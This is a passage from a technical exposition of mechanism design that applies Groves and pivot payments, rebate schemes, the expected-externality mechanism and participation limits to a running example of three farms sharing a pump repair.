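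In another 70 cases they chose 10, which is above their true value and spares the partner any charge. Homma and colleagues suggest that some of these people were being generous. In support of this, people chose 10 at most nine times in 400 when payoffs were hidden. Some of the misreporting in these experiments was therefore probably deliberate kindness, and explaining the rule better would not remove it. A concern for fairness could also lead people to block the project. When the member with the value of 9 reported 8, the other could stop the project by reporting 10 or less. Both then kept 20, whereas an honest report would have given 21 to the member who wanted the project and 19 to the other. In the published article's explained-rules treatment, three of the 20 people in that role often reported below their dominant strategies.

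### Members who can talk to each other

Green and Laffont proved that no Groves payment can withstand lies agreed within a group. Gantner and colleagues ran an experiment in Innsbruck that tested whether people find and use such lies. The 80 participants, in groups of five, decided on four projects in each of ten rounds. Everyone knew everyone's values and had payoff tables. Three members of each group shared one set of net values, and the other two shared another.

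| Project | Each of three members | Each of two members | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 30 | 10 | 110 |
| Beta | −20 | 40 | 20 |
| Gamma | −30 | −20 | −130 |
| Delta | 10 | −40 | −50 |

An efficient group would carry out Alpha and Beta, but the three-member majority would prefer Alpha and Delta. Reports could range from −60 to 60. If all three majority members reported −60 for Beta and 60 for Delta, they would win both decisions whatever the other two did, and none of them would pay a charge. Each would earn 40 a round instead of 10, while each minority member would lose 30 instead of gaining 30.

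Half of the participants could not communicate. The other half could chat, but only with members who shared their values, and their agreements were not binding. Participants without the chat showed little sign of collusion, even though the lie was simple and they had ten rounds to discover it. With the chat, the majority colluded, and increasingly so as the rounds went on.

The journal version, by Feri, Gantner and colleagues (2013), appeared in *Experimental Economics* in January 2013, though the publisher's current site gives March 2025, the date it was posted there. Feri and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which people make mistakes, but make costly ones less often. In the model, behavior depends on how much people believe that others in their position will make the same errors they do. A majority member who reports −60 alone risks a large charge, so lying is worthwhile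 only if that member expects the other two to do something similar, and talking creates that expectation.

### Short experiments and long-lived groups

People may learn how a rule works by repeating the same decision ten or twenty times, depending on what they can see. Attiyeh and colleagues found no learning with explanations alone, while many players in the Tokyo experiments settled on a dominant strategy within the first few rounds. Learning would be harder for the farms than it was for the Tokyo players. The experimenters told the players their values, which stayed the same in every round. The farms have new values each month, and twenty decisions would take them more than a year and a half.

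We also learn little from these experiments about how relationships affect reporting, because their designers deliberately removed them. Cason and colleagues never paired the same two people twice, and in the Tokyo experiments two people met only twice, without knowing it. This is the right design for isolating the incentives of a single decision, but it rules out returning a favour, punishing a neighbour who lied last month or building a reputation for honesty, all of which are possible in a group that expects to continue for years.

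Players also could not leave, so the Tokyo player with the value of 9 kept playing until the session ended, despite losing money in nearly every round of the pivot treatment. A farm in that position would probably complain, ask for a different cost share or quit, but a two-hour test cannot show which.

Collusion is the problem that the short experiments are most likely to understate. Strangers in Innsbruck agreed to misreport when all they had was a chat window, and farms on a shared pump talk all the time. But the minority in Innsbruck had no way to retaliate. Farms may have more reason to hold back, because they may need the farms they outvote on one decision for the next.

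## Returning the collected money as rebates

The pivot payment collects an average of 3 a month from the three farms. The term h_i can return money to farm i, and it can depend on anything except that farm's own report. But no three such terms bring the total payments to zero every month.

### Why the payments cannot always sum to zero

Let S be the total net value of the efficient decision, which is 30 when all three farms are high, 14 when two are high, and 0 otherwise. A Groves payment gives each farm the value that the other two report for the decision, so the three payments together count every farm's value twice:

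T_1 + T_2 + T_3 = 2S + h_1 + h_2 + h_3.

A balanced budget requires h_1 + h_2 + h_3 = −2S in each of the eight combinations of high and low farms.

Now add up both sides over the eight combinations, with a plus sign if the number of low farms is even and a minus sign if it is odd. The term h_1 is the same whether farm 1 is high or low, and those two combinations have opposite signs, so h_1 cancels. So do h_2 and h_3, and the left side adds up to zero. The surplus S adds up to

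30 − 3 × 14 + 3 × 0 − 0 = −12,

so the right side adds up to 24. The two sides therefore differ in at least one combination, and in that month money enters or leaves the group.

The same sum also sets a minimum for the average loss. Let L be the money a Groves rule collects in each combination. The signed sum of L is 24, whatever the designer chooses for the three terms. If the rule never runs a deficit, L is never negative, so its values in the combinations with a plus sign must add up to at least 24. All eight combinations are equally likely, so the average loss is at least 3 a month. The pivot payment reaches this minimum, because it collects 8 in each of the three combinations with one high farm, for a total of 24. No rebate that keeps the Groves form and never runs a deficit can therefore leave these farms better off on average than the pivot payment does.

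This proof does not apply to the majority vote because the vote does not use Groves payments. When values can vary smoothly, Holmström's uniqueness result shows that every truthful and efficient rule must use Groves payments, so none can balance the budget for a yes-or-no repair.

Exact budget balance is still possible for some decisions about amounts. Suppose three members choose a single number and each loses the square of its distance from their favourite. If the group picks the average, the total loss contains only squares of one favourite and products of two. Each term leaves out at least one member's favourite, so the designer can include it in that member's h_i and balance the budget exactly. With two members, the product involves both favourites, so this method fails.

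Green, Kohlberg and Laffont (1976), in *Partial Equilibrium Approach to the Free-Rider Problem*, cite a proof by Green and Laffont that Groves payments do not balance in general. Cavallo (2006), in *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste*, credits Leonid Hurwicz with the impossibility result for dominant strategies. Walker (1980), in *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism*, showed that in a broad class of problems, a rule that nobody can manipulate misses the full optimum virtually everywhere. Hurwicz and Walker (1990), in *On the Generic Nonoptimality of Dominant-Strategy Allocation Mechanisms*, extended this to continuous rules in any economy whose members cannot be divided into groups with no possible conflict between them. That includes ordinary exchange of private goods.

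### Splitting the money equally

Suppose the farms split the money collected through the pivot payment equally. In a month with one high farm, each farm gets back a third of the 8 collected, about 2.67. The budget balances, but a farm's report now affects its own rebate. When all three farms are low, honest reports lead to no payments. If one of them claims to be high, the other two become pivotal and pay 4 each, and the farm that lied receives 2.67 at no cost. Honest reporting is therefore no longer a dominant strategy.

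Honesty is still the better choice on average if the farms can only claim to be high or low. A low farm with honest neighbours expects −2.17 a month if it is honest and −3.83 if it claims to be high, because the false claim often causes a repair the farm does not want. A high farm expects 8.17 if it is honest and 1.83 if it claims to be low. If every farm is honest, the farms keep the whole surplus of 9.

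A farm that can report any number has a subtler lie available. A low farm with one high and one low neighbour can report a net value of −4.01 instead of −6. Its report still blocks the repair, but the other low farm now pays 5.99 instead of 4, which raises the lying farm's rebate by 0.66. A low farm has one high and one low neighbour half the time, and the lie carries no risk when neighbours' values are always +10 or −6. If those values could fall anywhere in between, they might total 5. An honest farm would then pay 5 to stop the repair, while one that reported −4.01 would fail to stop it and lose 6.

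Green and colleagues weighed the gain from such lies against this risk in groups of any size. They assumed that members' net values come independently from the same bell curve with a mean of zero. If σ is the standard deviation and N the number of members, the pivot payment collects on average

σ × √(N(N − 1)) × (√N − √(N − 1)) / √(2π),

which is close to 0.2σ√N. With σ = 8, as for the farms, a group of 100 pays about 16 in total, or 0.16 each. A group of 10,000 pays about 160, or 0.016 each.

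These charges are small per person, but so is the benefit of the decision. In the same model, the efficient decision is worth about 0.4σ√N to the whole group, so the charges take roughly half of the benefit at any group size. If the mean differs from zero, the charges shrink much faster as the group grows, because one member can hardly ever outweigh the rest. In that case, however, Green and colleagues observe that the group almost certainly knows the right decision before asking its members.

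With equal rebates, a member's best report differs from the truth for two reasons. The member gets back a small part of their own charge, which encourages exaggeration. The report also changes what other pivotal members pay, which pushes the best report towards zero. Both effects weaken as the group grows, but so does the penalty for lying, since a lie rarely changes the decision, and it is not obvious which weakens faster. Green and colleagues proved that the best report converges to the truth if a member expects the others' reports to follow a bell curve, and that the probability of an efficient decision approaches one if net values are spread symmetrically around zero. For a large group, then, an equal split recovers the half of the surplus that the pivot payment would have lost, but these results do not guarantee this for a group of three farms.

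*Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* (2026) instead replaces the pivot payments with a set of rules that each balance exactly, and members do not know which rule will apply. Suppose the pivot payments are 6, 0 and 0. The organiser could prepare three rules, each paying the whole 6 to a different member. A member who judges every report by the worst rule that might apply then counts only the pivot payment and has no reason to lie. But if a member thinks the three rules are equally likely, they expect a third of the money, as in the equal split, and have the same incentive to shade their report.

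### Rebates that a member cannot influence

To keep honest reporting a dominant strategy, a member's rebate must depend only on the others' reports. In 1997 Martin Bailey proposed giving each member 1/n of what the pivot payments would have collected from the others alone. A farm with one high and one low neighbour would get 2, because those two alone would choose the repair and the high one would pay 6. In a month with one high farm, the two low farms each receive 2 out of the 8 collected. In a month with two high farms, each high farm also receives 2, although no pivot payments were collected.

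The rule therefore runs a surplus of 4 or a deficit of 4 with equal probability, so for these farms it balances on average. A reserve could cover the difference over time, although after a year it would typically be about 12 above or below its starting level. Someone other than the farms would have to lend the money and keep what was left over, because if the farms covered the balance themselves, their reports would again affect what they got back.

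Cavallo's rule never runs a deficit. For each of the n members, the organiser calculates the least that the pivot payments could collect in total, given the others' reports, whatever that member reported. The member receives 1/n of this minimum as a rebate and cannot change it by lying. Each minimum is at most the amount actually collected, so the n rebates together never exceed that amount.

Cavallo gives the example of one object and four people who value it at 10, 8, 5 and 4. The winner pays 8. The sale brings in at least 5 whatever the person at 10 reports, and the same is true for the person at 8, so each of them gets a rebate of 5/4. For each of the other two, the minimum revenue is 8, so each gets 2. The rebates return 6.5 of the 8 collected. With n people, the amount lost is 2/n times the gap between the second and third values, which shrinks toward zero as the group grows. Bailey's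 rebate is the same in an auction like this, and the rule is often named after both.

The same calculation always gives the farms a rebate of zero, because the least revenue is zero. If a farm's two neighbours together favour the repair, the farm could report being high, and nobody would be pivotal. If both neighbours are low, it could report being low, and again nobody would be pivotal. Apt, Conitzer and colleagues (2008) proved in *Welfare Undominated Groves Mechanisms* that the same is true of any public project with equal cost shares. They also proved that no Groves rule without deficits leaves the members at least as well off as the pivot payment in every case and better off in some.

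A member of a project can side with the others' combined preference so strongly that their disagreement no longer matters, whereas a bidder in an auction cannot remove the competition among rivals. Unequal shares can limit this power. Suppose farms A and B pay 15 each for the repair and farm C, which has no use for the water, pays nothing. The net values are −10 for A, +6 for B and 0 for C, so they skip the repair and A pays 6. C cannot report a net value below zero, so it cannot vote against the repair. It could free A from the charge by reporting a value high enough to bring about the repair, but then it would owe 4 itself. The group collects at least 4 whatever C reports, so C receives a rebate of 4/3. In *Undominated Groves Mechanisms*, Guo, Markakis and colleagues (2012) proved that for any group of three or more there are cases with unequal shares in which Cavallo's rule beats the pivot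 payment.

### Guarantees for the worst case

A designer who does not know how likely each value is can choose the rebate rule that performs best in the worst case. Hervé Moulin and, independently, Mingyu Guo and Vincent Conitzer found such rules in 2009 for auctions of identical objects where each bidder wants one. With one object and ten bidders, the best rule leaves at most 9/511 of the revenue (under 2%) unreturned, compared with up to 20% under Cavallo's rule. When the probabilities are known, the average result is a more natural target, and *Optimal-in-Expectation Redistribution Mechanisms* (Guo and Conitzer, 2008) presents auction rebates for that case.

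Public projects have proved much harder. In *Redistribution of VCG Payments in Public Project Problems*, Naroditskiy, Guo and colleagues (2012) measure a rule by the smallest share of the total value that it leaves with the members. That value includes the money saved when the project does not go ahead. Under the pivot payment, the share can fall to 1/n. Suppose one farm values the repair at just under 30 and the other two at zero. The three skip the repair and keep their 30, but each low farm pays almost 10, so the group is left with about a third of the 30.

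Naroditskiy and colleagues found the best rule for three members, which guarantees two thirds. For larger groups, they proved an upper bound on the guarantee and conjectured that some rule reaches it. *An Asymptotically Optimal VCG Redistribution Mechanism for the Public Project Problem* (Guo, 2019) gives a rule that guarantees (n + 1)/(2n) for any values. *Worst-Case VCG Redistribution Mechanism Design Based on the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Guo, 2023) uses a computer to search for better rules.

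| Members | Pivot payment | Guo's 2019 formula | Best computer-designed rule | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.84 |

In the 2023 method, a small neural network computes the payment term from the others' values. A solver finds the exact set of values for which the network does worst, the network trains on that case, and the cycle repeats. Guo starts from a larger network and prunes it, because tiny networks trained from scratch usually got stuck. The exact worst case matters because random sampling can overstate the guarantee. For one ten-member rule, testing 10,000 random sets of values gave an estimate of 0.765, while the true figure was 0.685. Wang, Zuo and Guo had relied on random samples in *Redistribution in Public Project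 Problems via Neural Networks* (2022). The solver becomes slow as groups grow, and at 20 members the gain over the formula is slight.

The method also produced a three-member rule short enough to write out. Let x and y be the other two members' values as fractions of the project's cost, with x the smaller, and let

c(x, y) = 2/3 + (2/3) max(x + y − 1, 0) + (1/6) max(5x + 3y − 2, 0).

As a fraction of the cost, a member pays c − (x + y) if the project goes ahead and c − 2/3 if it does not. For a low farm with one high and one low neighbour, c is 7/9, so it pays 1/9 of 30, or 3.33, instead of 4.

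Applied to all eight combinations, this rule makes the three farms poorer. The table shows the net amount that leaves the group each month.

| High farms | Chance | Pivot payment | With Bailey's rebate | Three-member rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 0 | −4 | 2 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 8 | 4 | 6.67 |
| 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 3 | 0 | 4.5 |

The three-member rule loses less than the pivot payment when one farm is high, but it charges the farms in months when nobody is pivotal. The rule that Naroditskiy and colleagues derived by hand has the same guarantee and takes 6 a month on average. A worst-case guarantee protects a group against the case where one farm wants the pump badly and the others don't want it at all. Farms that know their values are 20 or 4 don't need this protection, but they pay for it under these rules.

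The share is also easy to misread, because a rule can score well on it and still use up everything the group gained by asking. When one farm is high, the pivot payment leaves the group with 22 of its 30, or 73%, although the farms have paid 8 and received no water.

### Very large groups

The ceiling approaches 1 as the group grows, so a rule might be able to return nearly everything in a large enough group. Guo's 2019 paper has a second rule that does this if all values are fractions with a limited denominator, such as whole cents. But if the smallest positive value is a cent and the cost is fixed, nearly everybody in a very large group whose total value is near the cost must value the project at exactly zero. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* (Guo, 2026), if each of n members instead values the project at 1/n of the cost, the 2019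 rule takes almost three times the whole value of the decision from them. Many large public projects resemble this case, with each person benefiting a little.

The 2019 paper also reports that its rules lose nothing with at least 95% probability when 20 members' values are spread evenly between zero and the full cost. The values then add up to about ten times the cost, so the decision is rarely in doubt, and the pivot payment would also collect nothing in nearly all of these cases.

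Guo's 2026 rule drops the condition. A member's ideal payment depends on the total of all reports, but the rule must ignore the member's own report. It replaces that report with one drawn from the other members and averages over all possible draws. The resulting error is a known function of the unknown total, so the rule estimates the error in the same way, adds the correction, and repeats the process for the error in the correction. After m rounds, the remaining error is at most 1/(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m) of the average report. A small surcharge covers any deficit. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found this construction and a first proof, which no human could read, and Guo rewrote the argument in more than twenty passes.

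The proof settles a question open since 2012 by showing that the share members keep tends to 1 as the group grows, though extremely slowly. The paper's bound gives no useful guarantee below about ten thousand members, and it exceeds the one half that the 2019 formula already guarantees only above a hundred trillion members.

### Giving up a little efficiency

All these rules require the efficient decision every time. A group that relaxes this requirement slightly can balance its budget exactly and keep honesty a dominant strategy. Cavallo describes a scheme by Boi Faltings in which part of the group decides using the pivot payment and the remaining members receive the money. Green and colleagues considered a similar scheme in 1976, in which a random sample decides for a whole population.

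The farms could take turns sitting out, so that two report each month. They repair the pump if the two reported net values total more than zero, and all three still pay their shares of 10. If one reporting farm is high and the other low, the repair goes ahead and the high farm pays 6 to the farm sitting out. Neither reporting farm gets any of its own charge back, so truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for both, and no money leaves the group. The decision is wrong only when exactly one farm is high and a low farm is sitting out, which happens one month in four and loses 2. The farms therefore keep an average of 8.5 a month out of a possible 9, compared with 6 under the pivot payment.

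The scheme does worse when the farm sitting out has far more at stake than the others. If it has a net value of +30 and both neighbours have low values, the group loses a surplus of 18 that month. In a group of fifty, leaving one member out would rarely change the decision.

It is an open problem whether a computer can quickly find the rule with the highest expected surplus among those that are truthful in dominant strategies, balance the budget exactly, never leave a member with a payoff below zero, and always give the same decision for the same reports (Conitzer 2026, *Open problem*). If the rule may decide by lottery, the search is a linear program, which computers solve quickly for a fixed number of members. Without lotteries, several closely related searches are NP-hard, so no known method solves them quickly in general. A group can also keep the efficient decision and balance its budget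 exactly if it requires truthfulness only in the weaker, Bayesian sense.

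## Balancing the budget with expected payments, and who would still take part

A rule that is truthful only in the Bayesian sense can reward a member for the average effect of its report, whatever the others actually report that month. *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, used this in 1979 to balance the budget exactly, and Kenneth Arrow published the same idea that year. Economists call their rule the expected-externality mechanism because it pays each member the average benefit its report brings to the others.

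### The payment and its proof

Under a Groves payment, member i receives the value that the others report for the chosen decision. Under the expected-externality mechanism, i receives the average of that value over everything the others' true values might be:

γ_i(r_i) = E[ Σ_{j≠i} v_j(d*(r_i, v_−i)) ].

Here v_−i stands for the others' true values, E for the average over them, and d* for the decision that is efficient given i's report and those values. This incentive payment depends only on i's own report. The other members fund it in equal parts, so i receives in total

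T_i = γ_i(r_i) − (1/(n − 1)) × Σ_{j≠i} γ_j(r_j).

The budget balances no matter what anyone reports, because member i receives γ_i and each of the other n − 1 members pays 1/(n − 1) of it.

To show truthfulness, suppose the other members report honestly. Member i's share of their incentive payments doesn't depend on i's report, so i can ignore it. The rest of i's payoff is i's own value for the decision plus γ_i, and on average this sum equals the whole group's true net value under the decision that i's report produces. An honest report leads to the decision with the largest net value for every combination of the others' values, so no other report can do better on average.

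The second half of the proof assumes that members' values are independent and that everyone, including whoever computes γ_i, knows the correct odds. If a high farm had reason to expect high neighbours and a low farm low ones, the average in γ_i would not match what each farm expects. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet call independence very restrictive, because it means that everyone knows what everyone else believes. They also proved that balanced truthful rules exist for some correlated beliefs when each member has finitely many possible values. According to *Balanced Bayesian Mechanisms* (d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet, 2004), such rules exist for nearly all beliefs if the group has at least three members.

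### The three farms again

If a farm reports a high value, the repair goes ahead unless both neighbours are low. Its neighbours gain 20 in total if both are high, which happens a quarter of the time, and 4 if one is high, which happens half the time. The incentive payment for a high report is therefore 20/4 + 4/2 = 7. After a low report, the repair goes ahead only if both neighbours are high, so the payment is 20/4 = 5. Each farm then pays half of each neighbour's incentive payment.

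| High farms | Chance | Decision | Each high farm receives | Each low farm receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | repair | 0 | – |
| 2 | 3/8 | repair | +1 | −2 |
| 1 | 3/8 | skip | +2 | −1 |
| 0 | 1/8 | skip | – | 0 |

For example, when two farms are high, each receives 7 and pays (7 + 5)/2 = 6, and the low farm receives 5 and pays 7. No money leaves the group, so the farms keep the whole 9 a month, compared with 6 under the pivot payment.

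A high farm expects 7.5 from the decisions and 1 in money, for a payoff of 8.5. If it claimed to be low, it would expect 1.5. A low farm expects −1.5 from the decisions and −1 in money, for a payoff of −2.5. If it claimed to be high, it would expect −3.5.

Farms with only two possible values don't need the expected-externality mechanism, because the majority vote already gives them efficient decisions and a balanced budget, with honesty as a dominant strategy. d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet proved in *Incentives and the Existence of Pareto-Optimal Revelation Mechanisms* that such a rule exists whenever each member has just two possible values. The mechanism is more useful when members have more possible values, because such a rule may not exist then.

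If the payments are based on the wrong odds, a farm can gain by lying. Suppose each farm is actually high nine months in ten, but the payments are still 7 and 5. A low farm that claims to be high receives 2 more. The claim changes the decision only if exactly one neighbour is high, which happens 18% of the time, and the farm then loses 6. That loss averages 1.08, so the farm gains 0.92 on average by lying.

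Even with the right odds, the rule has a second equilibrium. If both neighbours always claim to be high, the repair goes ahead whatever the third farm reports, and a high report still pays 2 more than a low one. So the third farm also claims to be high, and the group repairs every month without learning which farms really are. d'Aspremont and colleagues mention that they have constructed, in other work, equivalent rules with a single equilibrium for nearly all cases, but a designer has to build in that property.

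### Members who would rather stay out

A farm that knows it is low this month expects to lose 2.5 by taking part, compared with 1.5 under the vote. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, pointed out this weakness of the 1979 rule, under which a person who already knows their own value may expect to do worse than with no agreement.

The problem disappears if members sign up before they learn their values, because each farm then expects 3 a month. d'Aspremont and colleagues give examples, including agreements to reduce pollution, joint research ventures and contracts between a firm and its suppliers. The commitment can be short if farms' values change every month. A low farm that must stay one more month expects −2.5 now and 3 next month, worth a total of +0.2 today at δ = 0.9.

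If each farm can leave after learning its value, a group of three can still keep every farm by using a different balanced rule. In a month with exactly two high farms, each of them pays 3 to the low farm, which receives 6, exactly its cost from the repair. Nobody pays in other months. On average, a farm pays 1.5 if it reports high and receives 1.5 if it reports low. A high farm then expects 7.5 − 1.5 = 6, and a low farm expects −1.5 + 1.5 = 0.

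Honesty is still best on average. A high farm that claims to be low gets 16 if both neighbours are high, because it benefits from the water and collects 6 in compensation. Otherwise it gets nothing, so lying earns it an average of 4 a month, compared with 6 for honesty. A farm that knew both neighbours were high would lie, which is why the rule is truthful only in the Bayesian sense.

All this assumes that a farm that stays out gets no water. If it could still benefit from its neighbours' repairs, staying out would be worth 5 a month to a high farm and 1 to a low one. The high farms would then have to pay 5 each to an outvoted neighbour instead of 3. The expected payoffs would be 5 and 1, so every farm would be indifferent between joining and staying out.

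### Why four farms cannot do the same

Suppose a fourth farm joins and the repair costs 40, so each share is still 10. The efficient decision is to repair when at least two farms are high, and the average surplus is 11.5 a month, or 2.875 per farm.

When a farm is low, the repair now happens if at least two of the other three farms are high, which is half the time. The low farm expects to lose 3, so it must receive at least 3 on average to take part. A high farm can collect the same money by claiming to be low. It would still get water half the time, worth 5 on average, so lying would earn it at least 8. The rule must therefore leave it at least 8 for telling the truth.

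Half the farms are high on average, so each farm must earn at least (8 + 0)/2 = 4 a month in expectation. The repair produces only 2.875. Therefore, no balanced rule can combine efficient decisions, honest reports and willing participation for these four farms. By the revelation principle, the same is true of haggling, voting and any other procedure. A coordinator could ask people for their values, work out what they would have done in the procedure's equilibrium and do it for them, and they would have no reason to lie.

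With five farms and a cost of 50, a low farm is outvoted 11 times in 16. The same calculation gives a required average of 5.5 per farm, but the surplus is only 2.625. With three farms, the requirement is 2 and the surplus is 3, which is enough for the compensation rule to work.

Suppose payments must make members willing both to take part and to report honestly. Kos and Messner (2011), in *Extremal Incentive Compatible Transfers*, proved that a given decision rule has such payments that also balance the budget exactly if and only if it has some that at least break even on average. The result assumes quasilinear payoffs but holds for any set of possible values. To apply it, one calculates the most that members can be charged under the two conditions and checks whether the expected total is negative.

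Outside money could fill the gap, but with five farms it would cost more than the decisions are worth. Four farms would need 4.5 a month for decisions worth 11.5, while five would need about 14.4 for decisions worth 13.1.

Without outside money, the farms have to give up some repairs that are worth doing. Four farms do best to repair when at least three are high and toss a coin when exactly two are. This keeps 10 of the 11.5. Five farms do best to repair only when at least three are high, which keeps 12.5 of the 13.1. The table gives the figures for larger groups, with the cost fixed at 10 per farm.

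| Farms | Surplus per farm if efficient | Least each must earn on average | Chance of repair if efficient | Chance under the best voluntary, balanced rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 2.875 | 4 | 69% | 50% |
| 5 | 2.625 | 5.5 | 81% | 50% |
| 10 | 2.31 | 5.97 | 83% | 27% |
| 20 | 2.12 | 6.56 | 87% | 11% |

With ten farms, the best rule keeps 13.6 of a surplus of 23.1, and with twenty it keeps 11.4 of 42.4. Twenty farms that require everyone's consent are worse off in total than they would be in five groups of four, each with its own pump at the same cost per farm.

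### Large groups and small trades

The decline in the last column continues towards zero. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved this for yes-or-no decisions that need everyone's agreement, when values are private and independent. Under very mild conditions, the probability that the group agrees to an efficient change falls to zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows from the start that the change is efficient.

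In a very large group of farms, about half are high, so the repair is almost certainly efficient and is worth about 2 per farm. Each low farm needs 6 to accept it. Because a single report has almost no effect on the decision, every high farm can claim the same 6 with almost no risk of losing its water. The group would then have to pay 6 to every farm, with nobody to collect the money from.

The difficulty can appear with only two people. Myerson and Satterthwaite studied one seller and one buyer of a single object, each of whom knows only their own valuation. They proved that if the ranges of possible valuations overlap and any value within them can occur, no voluntary rule without outside money produces a trade every time the buyer values the object more than the seller does. If both valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, efficient trade requires a subsidy of at least 1/6, which equals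 the entire expected gain from trade.

The best voluntary rule in that case allows a sale only if the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, and it keeps 84% of the possible gain on average. A simple game studied by Chatterjee and Samuelson achieves the same average gain. Both sides name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, both sides shade their prices in their own favor and so miss some good trades.

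Myerson and Satterthwaite also give an example that their theorem does not cover. The seller's valuation is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, with equal odds. If either side can refuse a fixed price of 2, they trade exactly when a trade is worthwhile. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that even a small chance of valuations in between would rule out an efficient result. The three farms avoid the problem for the same reason, because their net values cannot fall in between. If a farm's net value could fall anywhere between −6 and +10 with equal probability, efficient decisions would be worth about 7.1 a month to the three farms, but getting everyone to be honest and willing to join would take an outside subsidy of about 8.8.

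These proofs assume quasilinear payoffs. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that two parties can trade efficiently despite private information if they are risk-averse enough or their wealth affects their valuations strongly enough. They argue that realistic degrees of risk aversion can be enough.

### Compulsory membership and exclusion

A water board that can bill farms without their consent doesn't have to satisfy the participation constraint, so the expected-externality mechanism works for any number of farms. The low farms bear the cost, as they do under the vote. Dearden (1997), in *Efficiency and exclusion in collective action allocations*, considers an intermediate arrangement in which a majority can approve a project and bind the rest. This can allow a rule that fails under unanimity, but Dearden cites Mailath and Postlewaite's finding that in a very large group,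 the majority has to take an extreme amount from the minority.

Dearden proposes excluding some people from the benefit, as toll roads and cable television companies do. Members then have less reason to understate how much they value the benefit, because they risk losing access. But some people go without the benefit even though they value it at more than it would cost to include them. Dearden proves that an auction-like rule with exclusion approaches full efficiency as the group grows, provided the shared cost stays fixed.

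Exclusion does not help a large group of farms if the cost stays at 10 per farm. If only the high farms get water and each pays its full benefit of 20, they raise an average of 10 per farm across the whole group, because they are half of it. That just covers the cost and leaves no surplus.

### When one farm's value says something about another's

The impossibility results above also assume independent values. Farms in the same valley are likely to need water in the same months, and a payment rule can use this correlation to make lying expensive.

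Suppose two neighbouring farms have the same value, both high or both low, 60% of the time. A farm that reports a low value has to accept a bet on one neighbour's report. It receives 20 if the neighbour also reports low and pays 30 if the neighbour reports high. An honest low farm expects 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 30 = 0 from the bet. A high farm that claims to be low expects 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 30 = −10, a loss larger than the 8 that the lie earned a high farm in the group of four. A third farm can take the other side of the bet without gaining a new reason to lie, because its own report does not affect the outcome.

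Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that an outside organizer can use such bets to get honest reports without leaving members any reward for their private information. Kosenok and Severinov (2008), in *Individually rational, budget-balanced mechanisms and allocation of surplus*, proved that a group can get honest reports without outside money. For almost any pattern of correlated values, there is a rule under which members report honestly, take part voluntarily and make payments that exactly balance the budget, provided the group has at least three members and none has too many possible values compared with the rest. Such rules can carry out any way of deciding that has a nonnegative expected surplus, and can divide that surplus among the members in any proportions.

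In theory, this reverses the impossibility result, but the bets must grow as the correlation weakens. If the neighbours matched only 51% of the time, a bet that costs a liar 10 on average would need stakes totalling 500 instead of 50, even though the water is worth at most 20 to a farm. Farms that dislike risk or have little cash would refuse.

Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, object that such bets require the organizer to know how each member's beliefs about each other member change with its own value. They consider this unlikely in a large group, and they think a person's wants and beliefs about others should be able to vary separately. They study anonymous rules, under which a member's payment depends only on its own report and the overall pattern of the others' reports. They also assume that members may know a lot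 about their neighbours but have hardly any private information about the group as a whole.

Under these conditions, as the group grows, the outcome of any such rule approaches a constant that does not depend on what members want. The group therefore either keeps things as they are or forces a change on some people who lose by it. Lehrer and Neeman cite American oil fields, where landowners above the same deposit can gain by running it as a single unit. Owners generally agreed that this was efficient, but as late as 1975, up to 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas were not fully unified.

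Their theorem does not cover a common shock that nobody knows in advance, such as a drought that raises every farm's value at once. Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, studies that case without requiring everyone's consent and shows that a generalized version of the 1979 rule still gives efficient decisions and a balanced budget. But the rule depends on the assumed beliefs, and Hellwig proves that no efficient, budget-balanced rule can meet even a weak requirement of robustness to those beliefs.

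Members who meet repeatedly have another reason to stay, because they may lose later benefits if they leave. Athey and Segal (2007) use this in *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* to design a budget-balanced rule for linked decisions. Patient members will follow the rule without an outside enforcer.

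## The pivot payment when months are linked

As long as each farm gets a new value every month and a repair lasts only that month, the farms can repeat the pivot payment each month. At δ = 0.9, the payments are worth 30 today, out of a surplus worth 90.

Persistent values alone do not make the monthly pivot payment fail. A farm with a high value in March may be likely to have a high value in April too, but if the rule uses only April's reports in April, a false report in March gains the farm nothing later. The payment fails when a decision also affects later months, because it charges only for the current month's loss.

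Suppose a contractor will repair the pump only for two months at a time, at the usual 10 per farm each month, and each farm's value stays the same for both months. With one high farm and two low ones, the contract has a total net value of −2 in each month, so the farms should refuse it. If the high farm claims a value of 23, its reported net value of 13 exceeds its neighbours' combined loss of 12, and the contract goes ahead. Under the monthly pivot payment, the high farm pays 12 for the neighbours' loss this month. But it gains 10 in each month, worth 19 today, so it profits by 7 from lying. The neighbours lose 12 in each month, worth 22.8 today. If the high farm had to pay that amount, it would lose 3.8 by lying.

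One payment at the start is enough here because the farms already know both months' values. When members keep learning new information, the group has to ask them again each month, and each payment has to include the effect of that month's decision on the others from then on.

### Paying each member what the others receive

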